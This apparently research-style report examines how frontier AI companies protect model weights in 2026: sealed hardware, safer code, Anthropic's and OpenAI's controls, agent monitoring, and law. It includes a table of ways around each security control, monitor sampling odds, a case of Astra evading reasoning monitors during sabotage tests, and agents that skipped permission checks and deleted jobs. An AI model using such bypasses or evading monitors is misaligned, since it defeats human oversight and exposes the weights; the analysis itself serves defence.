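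Confidential computing is potentially the most useful defence here, because an intruder with full administrator rights on the host machine would still find only encrypted data. Its weak point used to be the AI chips. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's H100 chips encrypted data on its way from the main processor but left their own memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The newer B100 added encryption for both. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup on the newer generation of chips that protects the weights in the main processor, in the AI chips' memory and on every link between them.

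Another limit of sealed hardware is that it protects the area in which a program runs, but not the program itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, explains that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the software that serves the model has an exploitable flaw, an attacker can use it from inside the sealed area, where the weights are readable. A company therefore gains most from sealed hardware if it runs as little software as possible inside.

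Someone with physical access to a running machine can also break the protection. The same guide lists attacks that tap the connection to the memory, disturb the chip's power supply at a precise moment or open up the chip. These attacks require special equipment, so the threat comes mainly from states and people who work in the data centre. AI companies that rent their computers have to trust the cloud provider not to attack the hardware this way, even though the technology is meant to let them avoid trusting the provider's software and most of its staff.

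Thiergart and colleagues also found that the protection on Nvidia's newer chips depends partly on the main processor's sealed area, so a flaw there could expose the AI chips too. They found that current chips can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out.

These gaps help explain the interest in hardware built only to hold weights. For their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. Gekker and colleagues argue that methods borrowed from ordinary software may not be enough for weights. Engineers could design a module that resists physical attack and does very little besides run the model, which would leave fewer places for flaws.

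The ranking shows what these experts want, not how well such a module would work. Nobody can buy one yet. New security features in chips take years to develop, so chip makers would have to start well before AI companies needed them.

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced joint research on using confidential computing to protect both weights and users' data. In February 2026, Anthropic also listed a possible long-term project to study whether it could use the technology throughout its research and development, but it chose isolated networks and inference verification instead.

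### Safer languages and machine-checked proofs

AI can also help a company reduce flaws in the software around the weights. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in handling memory, which languages such as C allow and newer languages such as Rust mostly prevent. Rewriting a large program used to cost too much to justify for security alone. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described how one engineer, supervising Claude, moved Bun from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code.

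That is nearly 50,000 lines a day, far more than one person can read carefully. The team has to rely on automatic tests and on the Rust compiler, which rejects most memory mistakes before the program runs. Both may miss a new logic mistake, such as a login check that the AI left out.

The flaws that Anthropic's models found in 2026 also show the limits of safer languages. The virtual-machine program Firecracker had a memory flaw even though it is written in Rust. Programs this close to the hardware often have to switch off some of the language's checks. The container program runc is written in Go, which also prevents most memory errors, but its flaw was a logic error. The two Linux kernel flaws, however, were the kind of memory error that Rust is good at preventing.

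A machine-checked proof can rule out mistakes in logic as well. Programmers write a specification, an exact statement of what the software must and must not do, and then a proof that the code always meets it. A separate program checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Unlike a test, the proof covers every input, including ones nobody has thought of.

The specification can still be wrong or incomplete. A proof that a program never sends out more than a certain amount of data doesn't help if the intruder can use a different program, and it usually assumes that the hardware works as described. For now, the best candidates for proof are probably small programs with a simple job, such as the one that enforces an egress limit or the narrow interface between researchers and the weights. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked AI that writes more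 secure code fifth in importance and proofs of security properties ninth, with unauthorised copying as one example of what the proofs could prevent.

Sumner's project shows that such a rewrite is feasible, but Bun is a general tool for programmers, so the project is not evidence that anyone has used a rewrite to protect weights. It is unclear whether any frontier developer has rewritten or formally verified the systems that hold its weights. A company that had done so might not announce it. Anthropic, for example, removes details from its public roadmap that could reveal too much to attackers about its current protections.

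## What AI companies report about their security, and who checks it

Most of what the public knows about the defences AI companies have installed comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic publishes the most. It plans to issue a Risk Report every three to six months and keeps a public roadmap of safety goals. OpenAI described its 2026 measures mainly in announcements about one model, GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders have trouble checking either company's account because Anthropic redacts details that could help an attacker and OpenAI gives few details.

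### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic sorts its protections into tiers called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 sounds like RAND's SL3, but it is a different standard, and it covers filters against misuse as well as the security of the weights. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company aimed to protect ASL-3 weights from most attackers who don't work for a state. These include criminal groups, politically motivated hackers, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It put three groups out of scope:

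- state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new exploit chains or by recruiting an insider
- about ten other groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days
- sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

The August edition still covered criminals and corporate spies, and still excluded sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day chains. According to rud.is, Anthropic added that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of stopping the excluded attackers. Anthropic can assess its own security but has no inside view of its competitors' systems. Still, the *Financial Times* sources who put OpenAI and Anthropic at about SL3 would presumably agree with Anthropic's claim.

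Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider by access, not skill, so a mediocre engineer who can ask to work on the weights counts as one. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider such as a disgruntled employee. Anthropic therefore promises less protection against insiders than SL3 does, even if many of its technical measures match that level.

AI-found flaws make the second exclusion harder to apply. When Anthropic wrote it, a new chain of zero-days was a fairly good sign of a state or an unusually well-equipped group. If an ordinary criminal group got a model like Astra without its safeguards and built such a chain, the group would seem to be in scope because it has no state behind it, but it would be using the kind of attack that Anthropic says it can't reliably stop. In its roadmap, Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem by promising to maintain the rigour of its protections, but not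 a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

### Ten controls, six with hidden caveats

Anthropic published a list of ten notable security controls in February. The last column of this table is an outsider's guess at how an attacker might use an unknown software flaw to get around each one.

| Control | What it makes harder | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outbound data | Copying terabytes quickly or unnoticed | Take over the equipment that applies the limit |
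| Approval by a second employee | Opening the weights with one stolen login | Reach the file underneath the approval system |
| Only approved programs on staff devices | Running malware | Attack from inside an approved program, such as a browser |
| Hardware security keys | Stealing logins with fake pages | Use a session the employee has already opened |
| Only approved devices can log in | Logging in from the attacker's own computer | Take over an approved device |
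| Restrictions on cloud storage | Saving weights outside the company's systems | Send the data out by another route |
| Hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts | Using a stolen session for long | Finish within the hour |
| Separate network zones | Moving from an ordinary machine to a sensitive one | Exploit a service that the zones share |
| Central monitoring | Staying unnoticed | Disable or falsify the records on a captured machine |
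| Refusal of sensitive requests from unapproved networks | Using stolen keys from outside | Send the request from a machine inside |

Half of these controls mainly protect against stolen logins, which makes sense given how intruders have got into AI companies and their suppliers so far. These controls help less against someone who exploits a flaw on an approved laptop. The limits on outbound data and cloud storage are more useful in that case because they apply however the intruder got in.

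According to rud.is's summary, the August edition lists the same ten controls. Anthropic spent much of the time between the two editions strengthening its security, so the list is evidently too general to show improvement or decline.

In August, Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. This matters for layered defence because any three of the ten controls, picked at random, have about a 97% chance of including at least one with a redacted caveat. The caveats may be minor, such as an exception for one old system, or they may describe a way around the control. Anthropic has a good reason to keep either kind secret, so an outsider can't tell which kind was redacted.

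A company can also describe a control in good faith and be wrong about it. In February, Anthropic listed real-time filters against biological weapons among the protections on its ASL-3 models. It didn't know those filters had been off for its contractors since the previous May. After discovering the gap, it changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", as thezvi noted. An egress limit could fail the same way, for example at one computing site set up differently from the rest.

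Redacted reports are most convincing when a company admits something that makes it look bad. Anthropic has little to gain from falsely reporting a year-long failure of its filters or saying that states could steal its weights. Its reassuring statements are weaker evidence, especially when they depend on controls whose limits it has withheld. The reports also go out of date quickly. The August edition covers events up to 15 July, so it can't fully describe how Anthropic responded to the break-ins by AI models that became public later in July.

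### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In an April risk update, Anthropic reported that it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think the errors posed significant safety risks at that model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour wouldn't be enough for more capable models.

Early that month, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic later gave three reasons: Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, the company's own use of AI agents had outgrown its usual access controls and monitoring, and it was adding new infrastructure quickly.

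As a result, Anthropic:

- reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data
- set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default
- made internal services check each other's identity before communicating
- retired old configurations and shared internal services
- tightened the isolated environments in which it runs its workloads
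- expanded monitoring of individual machines.

These changes suggest that at least some clusters did not block outbound traffic by default until the spring. Nobody could have worked that out from Anthropic's February list, which included limits on the speed of outbound data. Such limits still let data out. Retiring shared services is also sensible because it reduces the risk that one flaw opens several layers at once.

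On 5 May, Anthropic postponed its study of isolated networks to put more resources into a goal it calls "Leveling up across the board", which is to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. Anthropic said this work would do more for safety than its original order of priorities. Nothing in its roadmap explicitly links the decision to Mythos. But Mythos probably influenced it, judging by the timing and because Mythos was one of the stated reasons for the April effort, which had much the same aim.

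The target date may be too late by Anthropic's own forecast. The company thinks it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI as soon as early 2027. Such a model would be far more valuable to a state than today's models, and the hardening might not be finished until several months after it arrived. Anthropic does expect to make significant progress before the target date.

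On 19 October, Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, because it is building its own data centres and running more "bare-metal" machines, which it uses directly, without a cloud provider's virtual-machine software in between. This removes the risk of an attacker exploiting a flaw in that software, but Anthropic has to do more of the work of protecting the hardware and its start-up software.

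### Watching the agents inside Anthropic

Anthropic has given more detail about how it monitors its own models, which matters if a company treats them as possible insiders. In February, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits Claude made and commands it ran for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 items a week, and after further filtering a researcher read about 20 records. By August, according to rud.is, the main monitor covered a quarter of the potentially important actions by common coding agents, and researchers read about 50 records a week. Coverage seems to have grown, although the figures measure slightly different things.

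Anthropic sampled only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model used tools, and rud.is noted that the incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating had all occurred in that category. If the monitor picks requests independently, it has an 18% chance of checking at least one request in an attack of 100. At the 25% rate, it would have a 90% chance of checking at least one in an attack of eight. It would still have to recognise that request as part of an attack.

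In one incident outside this coverage, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many other jobs. Anthropic found out because jobs were missing, so it might not have noticed an agent that quietly copied something instead. It believes the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring records to confirm this.

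Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. It also let a METR staff member spend three weeks attacking its monitoring system. The staff member found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic fixed. According to thezvi, none was as severe as those the company already knew about. This is only mildly reassuring, since it means Anthropic knew of worse ones.

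### OpenAI's measures for Astra

OpenAI announced its security measures in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) on 7 August, the day after it concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. It was introducing isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption for weights, and more monitoring. It also paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet the new requirements, so some of that work had been done under weaker controls than OpenAI now considered necessary.

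OpenAI's announcement does not identify the attackers these measures should stop, so readers cannot tell whether the "enhanced" protection for its weights should hold against a criminal group, an employee or a foreign intelligence agency. They can at least compare Anthropic's promise with RAND's classes of attacker.

According to the safety overview in Astra's system card, the technical document OpenAI published with the model in September, OpenAI also monitors the model's full working records, including its reasoning, and requires the model to pass an alignment evaluation before the company uses it internally. OpenAI reported a weakness in this monitoring. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol had, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks.

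Those tests show that Astra can sometimes hide when testers instruct it to, but they don't show that it tends to do so on its own. OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor to break security restrictions. But an intruder who took over an internal copy of Astra could give it similar instructions, so OpenAI should not rely on the monitor alone to catch a hijacked model. Encrypting saved copies would do little to prevent this, because the intruder would be using a running copy.

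### Other developers

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended protection at roughly SL2 for models that substantially help with cyberattacks, and higher levels for models that speed up or automate AI research. SL2 seems too low for a model like Mythos Preview or Astra, since a thief could use either to attack other well-protected companies. Google may well protect its models better than the framework recommends. It designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so it has to trust fewer outside providers.

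In February 2025, Meta promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* to restrict the most dangerous models to a few experts and to protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practical. The commercial condition lets Meta decide how much security is worth paying for. In August 2025, xAI wrote in its *Risk Management Framework* that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker. That is close to Anthropic's scope, but xAI gave less information for judging the claim.

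Chinese developers such as Z.ai and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their leading models, so nobody needs to steal those models once they are released. The developers still have to prevent tampering before release, because everyone who downloaded an altered model would get the altered version.

### Do the companies search their own systems?

The argument that AI companies benefit from flaw-finding models depends on the companies using those models on their own systems. Anthropic says that since developing Mythos Preview, it has used its models to look for weaknesses in the sandboxes that isolate training and testing. It also says that it asks unreleased models to break out of its virtual-machine software, and that an automated reviewer checks changes to infrastructure code before they take effect.

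Anthropic has not given counts like those from Mozilla and Microsoft with this description, so an outsider can't tell whether it searches all its important systems or mainly its sandboxes, or how long it takes to fix what it finds. In February, Anthropic listed a possible long-term research project to assess AI tools for finding flaws, writing patches and spotting unusual activity. In April, it chose two other projects. The security team may have taken up such tools in its ordinary work, but Anthropic's roadmap doesn't show how far the team has got.

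AI companies could publish more about these searches without much risk. They could report how many serious flaws they found and fixed in the past six months, along with the typical and longest repair times. These figures would reveal little to attackers about the flaws that remain, but they would be much more informative to everyone else than the statement that a company "uses AI for security".

### Which models to protect first

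*Closing the AI Security Gap*, the May 2026 essay that put the leading companies at about SL3, recommends that they start by better protecting the models they deploy internally. These models can be more capable than any the companies sell, and they are easier to isolate than a public service.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an internal model, than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models' abilities. A company that can't measure how capable a model is will find it hard to decide how much security the model needs. thezvi wrote that a theft of Model 2 would be extremely bad and criticised Anthropic for still protecting the model's weights only at ASL-3.

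One objection to protecting internal models first is that they can be only slightly more capable than public ones. Model 2 is only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which has the same weights as the public Fable 5. A thief who found Model 2 too well guarded could steal Fable 5's weights from a less secure site and give up little capability. Protecting internal models first is most useful when they are much more capable than the public ones, or when a company is holding back a model because it is dangerous, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

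Researchers also need access to a model to examine and modify it, and a company that relies on AI agents has thousands of programs using the model at once. Strict isolation could slow the work the company built the model for. The narrow interface that RAND recommended would be a reasonable compromise for most staff and agents. Anthropic's cut in permanent access is a step in that direction.

### Insiders at cloud providers

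Anthropic offers its models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so those companies' machines also process the models' weights. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that this breaks Anthropic's commitment to resist corporate spies, because spies who work for a cloud provider might be able to take the weights from its machines.

Whether Anthropic is keeping its promise depends on who counts as an insider. In February, it excluded insiders with lasting access to systems that process the weights, and it did not limit the term to its own employees. If the term covers a cloud provider's staff, a technician there who already has such access is out of scope, and Anthropic is keeping its promise. An executive at the cloud provider who orders a team to get access is harder to classify, because the executive could be a corporate spy, an insider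 who can request access, or both.

The wording affects trust in the promise more than it affects security. If Anthropic excludes cloud insiders, it can truthfully say that it meets its standard even though the standard doesn't cover some of the people best placed to steal the weights. Theft by the cloud providers themselves seems unlikely, because they would risk prosecution and their whole cloud business. A foreign agent on a provider's staff is a more realistic danger, but the standard also excludes states that recruit insiders.

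Confidential computing would reduce this risk but not eliminate it. Anthropic's own data centres would remove the cloud provider from some sites, though they would also make Anthropic responsible for guards, builders and hardware suppliers.

### The cost of better security

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy during its spring effort. Researchers also spent time on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Anthropic set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work, and most had met them by early summer. If the 150 engineers stayed for three months on average, they alone spent nearly 38 working years on it. A company of Anthropic's size can spare that much labor, but the delays to products and research probably set it back more.

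Some security measures inconvenience staff for as long as they are in place. Anyone who needs the weights has to wait for a second person's approval each time, and blocking outbound traffic breaks tools that staff use. People who find security too slow may look for ways around it. The unlogged agents with their permission checks switched off show how convenience can defeat a control, although in that case the cause was old instructions that nobody had revisited.

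Competition makes companies more likely to postpone security measures that slow research. In August, OpenAI was slowing Astra's release while Anthropic continued to use Model 2 internally. An analyst told Axios that this would most likely help Anthropic be the first to reach AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

But a company whose weights are stolen loses much of the lead it was trying to protect. The argument for security is strongest for theft by a rival state, which could use the stolen model in its own research. A shared security requirement would ease the conflict because every company would bear a similar burden.

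### Legal duties in California and the EU

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of security. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Companies may redact details for security reasons if they describe the kind of redaction and keep the full text for five years.

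SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. But theft or alteration of model weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency could copy a company's best model and run it quietly for years without the theft counting under that part of the law's definition.

Anthropic (2026) proposed a stricter rule in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June and written mainly for the US federal government. Any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights, or malicious change to them, would count as a critical incident even if nobody was harmed. Companies would still have 15 days to report it, starting from when they had good reason to believe it had happened, so the rule wouldn't help if a company didn't notice the theft.

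The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, which must include insiders and non-state outsiders. They must report a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights, within five days. The reports go to the authorities, so the public may not see them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

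The Code exempts a model from the security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This fits the argument that stolen weights lose value as open models catch up. The AI Security Institute estimated that open models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity. At that gap, a model might need protection under the Code for only about half a year after its release, though a comparison in cybersecurity alone wouldn't settle which model is more capable overall.

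Writing a framework that follows the Code is fairly easy. METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on this chapter, with suggested wording and blanks for companies to fill in. The sample helps companies cover the right subjects, but a regulator would need access to a company's systems to learn whether the company has the security its framework describes.

### Who can look behind the redactions

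Outside organisations also rate the companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave no company a grade above C+ in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Its reviewers relied on public documents and the companies' survey answers. Such ratings can show that a company has made no promise about weight security, but the reviewers do not try to break into its systems, so a company with excellent secret defences could score worse than one with a well-written framework.

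Anthropic gives its unredacted roadmap to all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that is supposed to represent the public interest in running the company. This is a real check on false claims, at least if the thousands of employees who can read the full text feel free to object. The Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not, and thezvi urged it to ask for one next time.

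METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic planned to revise the public text afterwards. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that even the revised report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR had seen some material that the public had not. Access to the unredacted evidence can therefore expose weak reasoning as well as missing facts. But METR's review did not cover weight security, where Anthropic's redactions matter most for theft.

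Members of the US Congress have also asked about security. After Anthropic disclosed the break-ins by its models, Representative Greg Casar demanded more information. A follow-up letter published by his office said Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. The answer would help anyone judge whether one hijacked agent could reach the weights. It would also help an attacker, so a confidential briefing would be more suitable than a public reply. A letter from a member of Congress doesn't oblige a company to provide either.

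In its June proposals, Anthropic asked governments to require independent evaluators who would see unredacted risk reports, question the company and publish their own conclusions. The evaluators would also say whether the redactions were appropriate. To stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to companies. Anthropic planned to publish another proposal by 15 December 2026 on evaluators who work inside AI companies.

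These evaluators would mainly assess dangers from the models, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A separate security rule would require companies to hire people to attack their systems regularly. These tests would cover weights, training infrastructure and insider threats, and companies would also have to tell the government what kinds of problems they had found and how far they had got with repairs. The evaluators might see a full description of the defences but not the results of these tests, unless the law gave them both.

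Each new inspector gives attackers another way to reach a company, because someone who holds a full account of its weaknesses is an attractive target. The people who misused Mythos Preview got to it through contractors. Anthropic's proposals would therefore require evaluators to have security that matches their access. Inspectors could also do much of their work on the company's premises, without taking the most sensitive documents away.

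Anthropic also wants governments to support trials in which their own agencies attack AI companies' systems, alone or with the companies. The British AI Security Institute has experience from Zero Energy, and could use the strongest available models against a copy of a real company's network. The test would have to include the company's security team and an attempt to move a dummy file as large as the weights, since the published tests have left both out.
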